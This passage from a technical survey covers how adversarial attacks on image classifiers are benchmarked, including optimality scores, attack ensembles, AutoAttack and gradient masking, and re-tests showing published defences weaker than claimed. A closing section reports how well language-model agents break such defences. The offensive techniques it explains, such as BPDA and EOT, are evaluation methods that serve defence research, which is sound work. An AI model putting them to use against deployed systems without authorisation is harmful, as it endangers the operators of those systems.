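- a network by Xiao and colleagues, whose activation function masks its gradients.

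Every attack may use at most 2,000 queries per image, counting both forward and backward passes. The benchmark wraps the network in code that counts the queries and, after the last one permitted, returns the correct label and a zero gradient so the attack can't make further progress. A fixed-limit attack divides its 2,000 queries among about ten perturbation limits, chosen by doubling or halving and then by binary search, which leaves roughly 100 steps at each limit.

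The optimality score compares an attack's robustness curve with the best curve that all the attacks produce together. For each image, the combined result is the smallest distance that any attack found. The score is

optimality = (ρε₀ − area for the attack) / (ρε₀ − area for the combined attacks)

where ρ is the network's clean accuracy, ε₀ is the smallest limit at which the combined attacks leave no image correctly classified, and both areas run from 0 to ε₀. An attack that found nothing would have an area of ρε₀ and score 0. An attack that matched the best distance on every image would score 1, or 100%.

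Suppose a network mislabels one of five images from the start and two attacks need these distances for the rest:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Area up to 1.0 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack P | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.46 | 94% |
| Attack Q | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | fails | 0.52 | 78% |
| Combined | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.44 | 100% |

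Here ρ = 0.8 and ε₀ = 1.0, so attack P scores (0.8 − 0.46) / (0.8 − 0.44) = 0.94. Failing on image 5 does not lower attack Q's score, because any distance at or above ε₀ counts as ε₀.

The hardest image still affects both scores, because it sets ε₀. If image 5 needed a distance of 3.0 instead of 1.0, P would score 99% and Q 95%, even though neither attack had done any better on the other images. A few very resistant images can push all the scores towards 100%, and a gap of one or two points may then reflect a noticeable difference in typical distances.

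The scores also depend on which attacks are in the pool. If a third attack found an adversarial example for image 4 at 0.3, the original P's score would drop from 94% to 81% and Q's from 78% to 67%. An attack that scores near 100% is close to the best results in the pool, but those may still be far from the smallest perturbations that would work.

### Which attacks lead

An attack's global score is the average of its scores over the networks for one dataset. These are the top two attacks for each norm. "Targeted APGD" runs APGD against several wrong classes and keeps the best result.

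| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 98.4%, FMN 85.3% | σ-zero 99.8%, FMN 87.5% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD 93.2%, APGD 90.9% | APGD 98.0%, PDPGD 97.3% |
| ℓ2 | DDN 92.9%, APGD 92.9% | DDN 98.6%, targeted APGD 98.1% |
| ℓ∞ | targeted APGD 97.6%, APGD 97.5% | targeted APGD 99.2%, PDPGD and FMN 98.2% |

Only σ-zero leads by a wide margin. Its score is near-perfect partly because the ℓ0 pool is small, with six implementations on CIFAR-10 compared with 42 for ℓ2. Cinà and colleagues dropped some implementations that had done badly on CIFAR-10, leaving six to ten per norm on ImageNet, so scores are hard to compare between the two datasets.

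*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports that σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD consistently outperform the other attacks. The best choice depends on the norm. For example, PDPGD leads in ℓ1 on CIFAR-10 but scores only 39.3% in ℓ0.

APGD's results are notable because, as a fixed-limit attack, it had to divide its queries among several limits. But it can be slow. In the benchmark's timing for ℓ1 attacks on ImageNet, APGD took 1,086 seconds, while PDPGD took 339 and scored 0.7 points lower.

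Nearly all the leading attacks normalise the gradient or use it only to choose a direction, so a tiny gradient doesn't mean a tiny step. The top attack in each norm also changes its step size during the run. The benchmark compares complete attacks rather than varying one feature at a time, so it shows only that these features correlate with success. BIM, which uses a fixed step size, still came third in ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10 with 94.6%.

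### Rankings on the two kinds of network

The global scores average over such different networks that they can't show whether adversarial training changes which attack is best, so the next table gives the ℓ2 scores, in percent, for individual CIFAR-10 networks. Each row uses the implementation of an attack that did best on the naturally trained network. PDGD is related to PDPGD but uses ordinary gradient steps.

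| Attack | Naturally trained | Adversarially trained (Wang) | Masked gradients (Xiao) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALMA | 98.9 | 98.4 | 37.6 |
| Targeted APGD | 98.9 | 97.5 | 93.9 |
| DDN | 98.0 | 96.6 | 83.2 |
| PDGD | 97.9 | 96.8 | 84.0 |
| APGD | 97.9 | 96.0 | 92.8 |
| FMN | 97.6 | 96.4 | 83.7 |
| FAB | 96.9 | 95.6 | 1.2 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 96.0 | 94.4 | 79.0 |
| PDPGD | 90.1 | 68.5 | 83.5 |
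| DeepFool | 67.2 | 50.0 | 0.9 |

The strongest attacks are almost the same on the naturally and the adversarially trained network, with slight changes in order by margins of about a point. The weaker attacks fall further behind on the adversarially trained network, where PDPGD loses 22 points and DeepFool loses 17. A poor choice of attack therefore matters more on that network, as in the controlled experiments.

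Results are similar in the other norms. In ℓ∞, targeted APGD ranks first on both networks. In ℓ0, the five attacks keep the same order, although FMN's score falls from 87.5% to 78.4%. The clearest change is in ℓ1, where targeted APGD scores 88% on the naturally trained network, behind ALMA, FMN, APGD and PDPGD, but 97% on the adversarially trained one, tied for the best score.

Masked gradients change the order of the attacks far more. FAB and DeepFool estimate the distance to the class boundary from the gradient, and both score about 1% on Xiao's network. Masked gradients may also explain why the attacks disagreed so strongly on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, whose first layer obstructs gradients, but much less on a DDN-trained network. Whether a network has useful gradients seems to matter more than how it was trained, but the benchmark includes only one ordinary network of each kind,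 which is too few to establish this in general.

DDN has the best average score in ℓ2, but ALMA beats it on both the naturally trained network and Wang's. ALMA's average is lower because it scores 82.8%, 62.5% and 37.6% on the other three networks. One of those is by Stutz and colleagues. In the later benchmark, a network by Stutz, probably the same one, had a robust accuracy of 0.0% at the reference limits for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. ALMA looks like the better choice for comparing ordinary naturally and adversarially trained networks in ℓ2.

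One library has two versions of DDN, and the second apparently leaves out the rounding. On the naturally trained network, the first version scores 93.3% and the second 98.0%. On Wang's network, they score 96.3% and 96.6%. Rounding thus lowers DDN's score more on the naturally trained network, as one would expect, since the perturbations there are smaller.

At least one of the lower scores must be wrong. On the naturally trained network, one library's version of APGD made a single forward pass and no backward passes, and its listed success rate of 5.2% is the network's error rate without attack. The formula gives such an attack a score of 0, but the listed ℓ2 score is 66.2%. The top attacks' scores are more trustworthy because independent implementations of the same attack often agree closely.

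### The effect of code and default settings

Two implementations of the same attack can differ in score more than two different attacks do. For ℓ1 perturbations on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code scores 90.9%, while the version in the ART library scores about 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to the number of random starts, which is one in the original and five in ART. The extra starts use up queries at the same perturbation limit, so the run ends before the attack has tried smaller limits.

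The gap is even wider on the two ordinary networks. The original code scores 96% on the naturally trained network and 97% on Wang's, while ART's version scores 12% and 3%. More random starts normally make an attack stronger, so the low scores reflect the cap on queries more than the quality of the code. The difference might be much smaller with a higher cap.

On ImageNet, the original APGD is weaker than the version in another library, AdvLib. It scores 36.2% in ℓ2 and 39.1% in ℓ∞, against 95.9% and 97.0% for AdvLib's version. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original runs used cross-entropy as the loss while AdvLib uses DLR. The difference in loss is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because changing the loss usually moves robust accuracy by only a few points, and on the CIFAR-10 networks the original scores slightly higher than AdvLib's version on average in both norms.

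Some versions of FAB and Carlini–Wagner use extra computation at each step because they compute the gradients of two logits separately, although one backward pass would give the gradient of their difference. They can therefore take fewer steps before they reach the cap.

Cinà and colleagues ran nearly every attack with its default settings. This keeps the benchmark from tuning one attack more carefully than another, but a bad default can make a good attack perform poorly. Brendel and colleagues' attack was among the best in the MNIST comparison by Pintor and colleagues, but the Foolbox library's version is among the worst here, with an ℓ2 score of 30.9% on CIFAR-10. The attack needs a misclassified image to start from. On the naturally trained network, it made 634 forward passes and no backward passes, and its success rate of 5.4% was barely above the network's own error rate. It evidently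 never found a starting point for most images, so its score is almost no evidence of how well its search works.

### Building an ensemble from complementary attacks

No attack in AttackBench reaches a global score of 100%, so each misses some adversarial examples that others find. Scionis and colleagues use the term "attack frontier" for the best distances found by a pool of attacks, and try to get close to it with a limited number of queries.

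Their pool contains seven attacks that search for the smallest perturbation: σ-zero, FMN, PDPGD, PDGD, ALMA, DDN and APGDmin. Each can run untargeted or targeted at each of the nine most probable wrong classes, and all except ALMA and DDN can also run from five random starts. Each run lasted at most 1,000 queries, and they recorded the smallest perturbation found so far after every 10. They ran the attacks on 30 defended networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images per network and norm.

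A greedy procedure then decides how to spend the queries:

1. Start with no attacks.
2. For every attack, work out how much the ensemble's average optimality score would rise if that attack received more queries.
3. Divide each gain by the number of queries it costs, and make the change with the highest ratio.
4. Repeat until the queries run out or no change helps.

For example, if 200 queries for one attack would raise the score by 3 points and 1,000 for another would raise it by 8, the first change is chosen because it adds 1.5 points per 100 queries, compared with 0.8 for the second. Scionis and colleagues saved the ensembles at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger ensemble extends the previous one, so a user can continue an evaluation without starting again.

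The procedure can leave out the attack with the highest individual score, because an attack adds little if it finds the same perturbations as the attacks already chosen. DDN leads AttackBench in ℓ2 but receives no queries in any of the ℓ2 ensembles, which use ALMA, PDGD and APGDmin instead. In ℓ0, by contrast, σ-zero and its restarts take 3,200 of the first 4,000 queries.

Scionis and colleagues built the ensembles using 17 of the networks and tested them on the other 13. The average scores on the two groups differed by less than 0.4 points, so the ensembles perform about as well on new networks, at least on ones from the same sources.

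### How the ensembles compare with AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues scored AutoAttack over the whole curve by running it at ten limits for each network and joining the points with straight lines. They also compared robust accuracy directly at the reference limits. The table covers the 13 test networks and the 12,000-query ensembles. The mean scores for AutoAttack are calculated from its scores on the individual networks.

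| Norm | Mean score, AutoAttack | Mean score, ensemble | Networks where the ensemble is at least as strong, whole curve | The same, reference limit | Mean robust accuracy under the ensemble, compared with AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

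The whole-curve comparison favours the ensembles in one respect, because the frontier comes from the same pool as the ensembles and doesn't count AutoAttack's successes. Joining ten points with straight lines can also misstate AutoAttack's area. Robust accuracy at the reference limit avoids these problems, but it favours AutoAttack because Scionis and colleagues chose the ensembles for their performance over the whole curve.

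In ℓ∞ at the reference limit, AutoAttack does slightly better. It leaves a lower robust accuracy than the ensemble on eight of the 13 networks, the same on four, and a higher one on one. The largest gap is 0.9 points. Across all 20 CIFAR-10 networks, the ensemble never lowers AutoAttack's figure by more than 0.2 points. This supports RobustBench's main ranking, because a different set of strong attacks with up to 12,000 queries found very few adversarial examples that AutoAttack had missed.

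AutoAttack is less reliable in ℓ2 on ImageNet. For one adversarially trained network, it left a robust accuracy of 20.3% at a limit of 3.0, and the ensemble reduced this to 15.5%. The gap was about four points for two others. All ten ImageNet networks had been trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, so these tests used a different norm from training. On CIFAR-10, the largest gap in ℓ2 was 1.5 points.

Query counts are hard to compare directly because AutoAttack's are for one perturbation limit, whereas an ensemble produces the whole curve. AutoAttack used between 192 and 6,691 queries per image on the ℓ∞ test networks, with the fewest on networks that were easy to fool.

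### Ranking networks without choosing a limit

The same distances can rank networks. For each image, Scionis and colleagues take the largest distance that any network in the collection achieves under the ensemble. These distances form the defence frontier, the curve of an imaginary network that matches the most robust real one on every image. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is

DOI = area under the network's curve / area under the defence frontier

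With two networks and three images, it works like this:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Mean distance (area) | DOI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network X | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 80% |
| Network Y | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 60% |
| Defence frontier | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 100% |

The DOI has the same denominator for every network, so it ranks networks by their mean distance, counting the distance as zero for images misclassified before the attack. Adding a network can lower the other networks' scores by raising the frontier, but it can't change their order. Averaging over all perturbation limits, as the index does, is as much a choice as picking one limit.

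Comparing two networks by robust accuracy at one limit can give a very different result from comparing them by DOI. At the ℓ2 reference limit of 0.5, Wang's CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of 70.3%, and Maini's, which was trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations together, has 58.9%. Their curves cross at a larger limit, and Maini's network has the slightly higher DOI, 60.4% to 59.5%. In ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair whose curves cross beyond the reference limit. Both are ImageNet networks, and one leads by almost nine points at 4/255 but by only 0.9 points in DOI.

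Scionis and colleagues also ranked the networks by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ten limits on perturbation size. Across these limits, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by five or more places in ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two places in ℓ∞. A network's rank at one limit is therefore a poor summary of its general robustness.

Still, the count of moves may overstate the instability, because a small difference can move a network five places when many networks are close together. In the ℓ2 ranking by DOI, for instance, the networks in 9th and 14th place are 2.3 points apart. Some movement is also inevitable, because at very small limits the ranking must approach the ranking by clean accuracy.

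The norm matters more than the limit. In each norm, the CIFAR-10 network with the highest DOI is one that was trained for that norm. These are the ranks of those four networks out of 20:

| Network | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best in ℓ0, trained in ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Best in ℓ1, trained in ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| Best in ℓ2, trained in ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Best in ℓ∞, trained in ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |

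Two networks by Rade can be compared more closely because both are ResNet-18s. The one trained in ℓ2 has DOIs of 50% in ℓ0, 64% in ℓ1, 82% in ℓ2 and 55% in ℓ∞. The one trained in ℓ∞ has 24%, 24%, 56% and 71%, respectively. It did better only in ℓ∞, the norm used in RobustBench's best-known ranking.

### Comparing two upper bounds

Scionis and colleagues suggest a way to save queries when comparing a new network with an established one that has already been tested with the 12,000-query ensemble. A developer first tests the new network with only the 4,000-query version. If its curve is already lower everywhere than the established network's, the developer can reject it, because more queries can only lower the curve further. In their example, a developer could reject Maini's network this way after comparing it with an ℓ∞-trained network by Gowal.

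The argument is sound for deciding which network will do better under these ensembles, but it doesn't prove that the rejected network is less robust. Both curves are upper bounds, and the established network's true curve could also lie well below its measured one. Rejecting a network is safest when the gap between the measured curves is large and the attacks are known to work well on both networks.

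That condition also limits comparison with naturally trained networks. AttackBench includes a naturally trained network for each dataset, but it scores attacks against a separate frontier for each network, so its scores can't be used to compare networks. The DOI can be used for this, but the 2026 collection has no naturally trained networks. Adding them would show what adversarial training gains over the whole curve in all four norms.

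Networks that mask their gradients are harder to evaluate, because all the attacks in the 2026 pool follow gradients and all but one use default settings. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't faithfully evaluate defences that obscure gradients or contain parts without usable ones. More queries may not help, because every attack could fail for the same reason, and the frontier would then be too high. AutoAttack has some protection against this, since one of its four attacks works without gradients.

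## Re-evaluations that found higher success rates than first reported

A low success rate can mean that few adversarial examples exist within the limit, or that the attack failed to find them. If a second attack on the same network succeeds much more often, the first one missed examples that existed. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty published defences that later analysis has shown to be ineffective. Re-tests barely change the results for naturally trained networks, because standard attacks already reduce their accuracy to almost zero. They have lowered accuracy under attack by a few percentage points for most adversarially trained networks, and to nearly zero for many other defences.

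### Gradients that don't help the attacker

The most common reason an attack fails is gradient masking, where a network's gradients don't help the attack find adversarial examples that exist nearby. Suppose a network classifies images that have a single value between 0 and 1. It rounds the value to the nearest tenth, r, then gives "cat" the logit 5.5 − 10r and "dog" the logit 0. For a cat image with the value 0.52, r is 0.5 and the cat logit is 0.5, so the label is correct. The gradient is zero there because very small changes to the value don't change r. But at 0.56, r is 0.6 and the cat logit is −0.5, so the network labels the image "dog".

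An adversarial example therefore exists within a limit of 0.04, but FGSM can't find it. The rounded value is 0.5 everywhere between 0.45 and 0.55, so the gradient is exactly zero and FGSM doesn't change the image. Random guesses within the limit would succeed about one time in eight.

An attacker can get around this by ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient. The cat logit then appears to fall by 10 for each unit of x, so FGSM raises the value by 0.04 and succeeds. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, named this technique backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It runs the real network forwards and replaces the troublesome step with a smooth approximation only on the way back. They described three forms of masking, each with its own remedy:

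- **Shattered gradients** come from steps such as rounding, or from limited numerical precision. BPDA is the usual remedy.
- **Stochastic gradients** come from defences that alter the image or the network at random, so the gradient of one run is a poor guide to the next. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT).
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from defences that process the image through many rounds of computation before classifying it. The attacker can sometimes search over another variable that generates only images the processing leaves unchanged.

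### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, by Papernot and colleagues, trains a second network on the probabilities that a first network produces. Both networks divide their logits by a constant during training. After training, the second network skips this division, so its logits become much larger and the cross-entropy gradient can round to zero, as in the earlier example with logits of 400, 200 and 0.

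The reported success rate of attacks on these networks was 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner raised it to 100% with their own attack, which avoids the rounding by computing its loss directly from the logits.

In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison on 100 images. Robust accuracy was 95% under the original attack, 99% under APGD with cross-entropy loss, and 0% under APGD with the DLR loss. Changing only the original attack's loss, so that it was computed from the logits, lowered robust accuracy from 95% to 1%.

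### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were argued to be robust in the white-box setting but had no proof. Seven of the defences masked gradients. New adaptive attacks, designed with full knowledge of the finished defence, broke six of those seven completely and one partially.

The table gives accuracy under attack for some of the defences:

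| Defence | What it does | Reported (%) | Re-tested (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometer encoding | Replaces each value with a row of ones and zeros | 50 | 0 |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | The same, trained on attacked images | 80 | 30 |
| Input transformations | Rebuilds the image, for example from patches of clean images | over 60 | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | 32.8 | 0 |
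| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards a more probable one | 46 | 9 |

Thermometer encoding with ten levels turns the value 0.66 into 1111110000. A small change to the value usually leaves the encoding unchanged, so the gradient is zero. In the defence's own paper, adversarial examples made on a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, but an attack with full access reduced it only to 80%. This was a sign of trouble, because an attacker with more access should do at least as well.

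Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy claimed for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, and they list it as 47%. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training lowered accuracy to 30%, because the attack used in training was too weak to prepare the network for a stronger one. The other defense whose claimed accuracy they could not reduce was also a form of adversarial training, but its claim was modest. Its accuracy was about 15% at a perturbation limit of 0.015, where Mądry and colleagues' network had more than 70%.

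Adversarial training can also mask gradients unintentionally. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained MNIST networks against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together. Training against ℓ∞ attacks encourages the thresholds described earlier, which leave little gradient for gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks to use. These attacks miss many adversarial examples during training, so the network doesn't learn to resist those examples. The networks kept only about 50% accuracy against the three kinds of attack combined. Testing with the same weak ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks would have overstated their robustness.

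### DeepSec and averages over weak attacks

DeepSec, a platform that Ling and colleagues published in 2019, compared many attacks and defences using shared code. Carlini (2019) found errors throughout the platform in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*. DeepSec's FGSM succeeded on 30.4% of MNIST images at a limit of 0.3, while a new implementation reached 66% on the same network. Its PGD reached 82.4%, although earlier work had reported 100%. Success rates from sixteen runs of DeepSec's FGSM code had a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, so many of the differences between attacks could be due to chance.

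DeepSec also judged each defence by its average result over all the attacks. Suppose four attacks leave one network with accuracies of 90%, 85%, 80% and 5%, and another with 60%, 55%, 50% and 45%. The first has the higher average, 65% against 52.5%, but the best attack leaves it with 5% accuracy, compared with 45% for the second. Adding more weak attacks to the test would raise the first network's average further without making it more robust. On CIFAR-10, stronger attacks had already shown that the defence with DeepSec's best average was less robust than Mądry and colleagues' network in every norm tested.

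The same problem affects averages over different kinds of perturbation. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, describes a benchmark of 16 networks and nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. In the worst case over the attacks, the networks were less accurate than random guessing, even where their average robustness had improved.

DeepSec made its adversarial images on an undefended network and reused them on the defended ones, although it described the tests as white-box. It also tested defences only on images that had fooled the undefended network, which distorted the comparison between attacks. Against a PGD-trained network, a one-step attack aimed at the least likely class succeeded on 39% of its 134 images, while the iterated version succeeded on 16.3% of its 1,000. The iterated attack therefore fooled the network about 163 times, compared with 52 for the one-step attack.

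DeepSec's version of PGD training was faulty too. It mixed in clean images, used a small network and stopped after 20 passes through the training data instead of 83. Carlini suggests these differences may explain why DeepSec found a weaker form of adversarial training to be better.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack in 2020 so that researchers could run a strong test without tuning it for each network. It combines four attacks:

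1. APGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
2. APGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss, aimed in turn at each of the nine most likely wrong classes.
3. FAB, aimed at the same nine classes.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if it survives all four.

Croce and Hein tested 49 published networks that always give the same output for the same image. For 48 of them, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks, and more than 30 points for eight of those. For the remaining network, whose creators had run PGD from 180 starting points, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the reported one. The median drop over the 46 networks in the main results was only 3.9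 points.

The table shows robust accuracy in percent for eight of the networks. The last two are for MNIST and the others are for CIFAR-10.

| Network | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carmon | 62.5 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| Mądry | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
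| Zhang and Xu | 68.7 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| Xiao | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Pang | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Mądry, MNIST | 89.62 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |
| Taghanaki, MNIST | 64.25 | 30.50 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Carmon's and Mądry's adversarially trained networks lost between one and three points. The networks by Xiao, Pang and Taghanaki used other defenses and lost 31 to 64 points. But two networks trained with variants of adversarial training, one by Zhang and Xu and one by Wang and Zhang, also lost 32 and 40 points respectively. Both seemed highly robust under the cross-entropy attack and Square Attack, but the two targeted attacks succeeded against them much more often.

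Each of the four attacks does badly on at least one network in the full results. On its worst network, APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy 89 percentage points higher than the best attack did. The largest gap was 70 points for Square Attack and 59 for FAB, but under 12 for targeted DLR.

Using AutoAttack, Croce and Hein also measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all nine randomised defences, by more than 10 percentage points in seven cases. They averaged 20 gradients at every APGD step when attacking the nine defences.

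### Checks for a failed attack

If an attack is searching well, giving the attacker more freedom or more knowledge should never reduce its success. Most diagnostic checks follow from this:

- With no limit on the perturbation, success should reach 100%, and raising the limit should never lower it.
- Once an attack has run long enough, more steps should make no difference. One paper by Pang and colleagues used 10 steps of PGD and reported a robust accuracy of 48%. In Pintor and colleagues' test, 100 steps reduced it to 0%.
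- An iterated attack should beat a single step. If FGSM succeeds more often than PGD, PGD has probably become stuck.
- A white-box attack should beat adversarial examples transferred from another network, and it should beat attacks that use no gradients.
- Trying 100,000 or more random perturbations within the limit should not turn up an adversarial example where a gradient-based attack found none.

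Xiao's network fails the fourth check, since Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 20.44% while the best gradient-based attack reduced it only to 32.34%. Many adversarially trained MNIST networks also fail the check, but by less. Square Attack did better than all three gradient-based attacks on eight of the nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested. It beat the best of them by two percentage points on Mądry and colleagues' network, which is further evidence that this network's thresholds obstruct gradients.

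A failed check is good evidence that an attack needs improvement, but a network can pass every check and still mask its gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected to a trend of treating Athalye and colleagues' list of warning signs as a sufficient test, particularly for defences that add random noise. Athalye and colleagues had said that the list might not cover every case.

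Pintor and colleagues turned the checks into six indicators that a program can compute from a single attack:

| Indicator | What sets it off | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or can't be computed | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more on average within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 | EOT |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but its final image isn't one | Keep the best image |
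| Incomplete optimisation | The last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a substitute network but not the defended one | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit | A different loss |

They applied the indicators to defences whose original evaluations were mostly known to be wrong, then corrected the attacks. These are the robust accuracies in percent, on 100 images each:

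| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Corrected attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k-winners-take-all (Xiao) | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 |
| Random input transformations | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Detector based on the effect of noise and attacks | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
| JPEG compression | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 |
| Rejection of unusual images | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 |

Every original attack in the table triggered at least one indicator. PGD triggered none on either a naturally trained network (0% robust accuracy) or an adversarially trained one (48%). The two versions of APGD would have missed much of the weakness in some of these defences, so automatic attacks don't remove the need for adaptive ones.

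Pintor and colleagues also ran APGD on six newer networks, most of them from RobustBench. With no limit on the perturbation, it failed on at least two of ten images for each network and on all ten for one by Stutz and colleagues. Pintor and colleagues concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. APGD left Stutz's network with 90% accuracy at 8/255, but the network apparently scored 0% in Scionis and colleagues' benchmark, so the conclusion was probably right in that case.

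The warning is harder to interpret for the other five networks. An attack can get stuck far from the original image and still be good at finding adversarial examples close to it. Scionis and colleagues' ensembles barely lowered AutoAttack's ℓ∞ results on CIFAR-10, so the robust accuracy of these networks at 8/255 seems about right.

### Newer defences, old problems

Many recent re-evaluations concern purification, in which a second network cleans the image before the classifier labels it. DiffPure, an influential example, adds noise to the image and then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that works in many small steps. This makes the gradient random, and calculating it takes a lot of computing power.

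*ADBM* (2024) describes flaws in three successive evaluations of DiffPure. The original evaluation used an approximate gradient to save memory. The second used a better approximation. The third computed the full gradient but used too few steps or too few random samples. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) combined exact gradients with EOT and found DiffPure and a similar defence less robust than first claimed. It used PGD instead of AutoAttack because AutoAttack's version for randomised networks is sometimes weaker on these defences than its standard version.

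*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites an estimate that diffusion-based defences have 46.84% robust accuracy under PGD with full gradients and EOT, and another of 16.8% once the evaluators controlled the randomness. The second figure doesn't necessarily mean that the first attack failed, because an attacker who can rely on fixed random numbers has an easier task. Athalye and colleagues let the attacker know how a defence draws its random numbers, but not which ones it will draw.

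*Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress an image and reconstruct it. Adaptive attacks exposed gradient masking in one of them, Hyperprior, but only slightly lowered the accuracy of two others with more realistic reconstructions. For one of these two, the attack with true gradients was the strongest or close to it, as expected without masking. At the large perturbation limit of 16/255, however, an attack with approximate gradients sometimes worked better, so there may be some masking further from the original image.

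Masking can also occur without a defence designed to cause it. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked networks that read marks on ballots and found zero gradients in two of them, because their output probabilities had rounded to exactly 0 and 1. The usual DLR loss needs at least three classes and these networks have two, so the paper used a modified version, which solved the problem. Masking can therefore understate attack success on naturally trained networks as well as adversarially trained ones.

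*Auto-ART* also cites Li and colleagues, who found that some settings of TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, mask gradients and make the network look more robust than it is. According to *Auto-ART*, no single procedure yet deals with masking in every kind of system.

### Language-model agents as attackers

Re-evaluating a defence usually requires an expert to get old research code running and then adapt an attack to it. Carlini and colleagues created AutoAdvExBench to measure whether language models can do this. It contains 51 working implementations of defences from 46 papers, plus 24 simplified defences from a course on the subject. An agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and a defence counts as broken if the agent's attack reduces accuracy to less than half of its value on clean images.

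The agent works in four steps: run the defence on an image, make it differentiable, attack it with FGSM, and extend the attack to PGD. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the real defences in the March 2025 version of the paper. With it, the agent completed the first step for 31 of the 51 defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. When gradient masking caused PGD to fail, the agent never found the right fix. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that don't exist in that version.

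The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reported that, by July 2025, the best single model, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the real defences and an ensemble of agents broke 37%. The ensemble broke 87% of the course exercises. Language models have improved a lot since then, so these rates probably understate what agents can do today.

An agent's failure to break a defence, like any other failed attack, is weak evidence that the defence works. But some attacks may fail because the defence does work. Under AutoAttack, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network keeps 44.04% accuracy, slightly more than half of its clean accuracy of 87.14%, so by this standard even a strong attack doesn't break it.

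### Comparability and shortened tests

Defenders of standard tests reply that a fixed procedure at least makes results comparable. Adaptive attacks depend on the skill and effort of their designers, so two networks tested by different people may have faced very different attacks. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that reporting robust accuracy alongside clean accuracy allows comparisons across architectures and training methods, but that the result is sensitive to the attack's settings.

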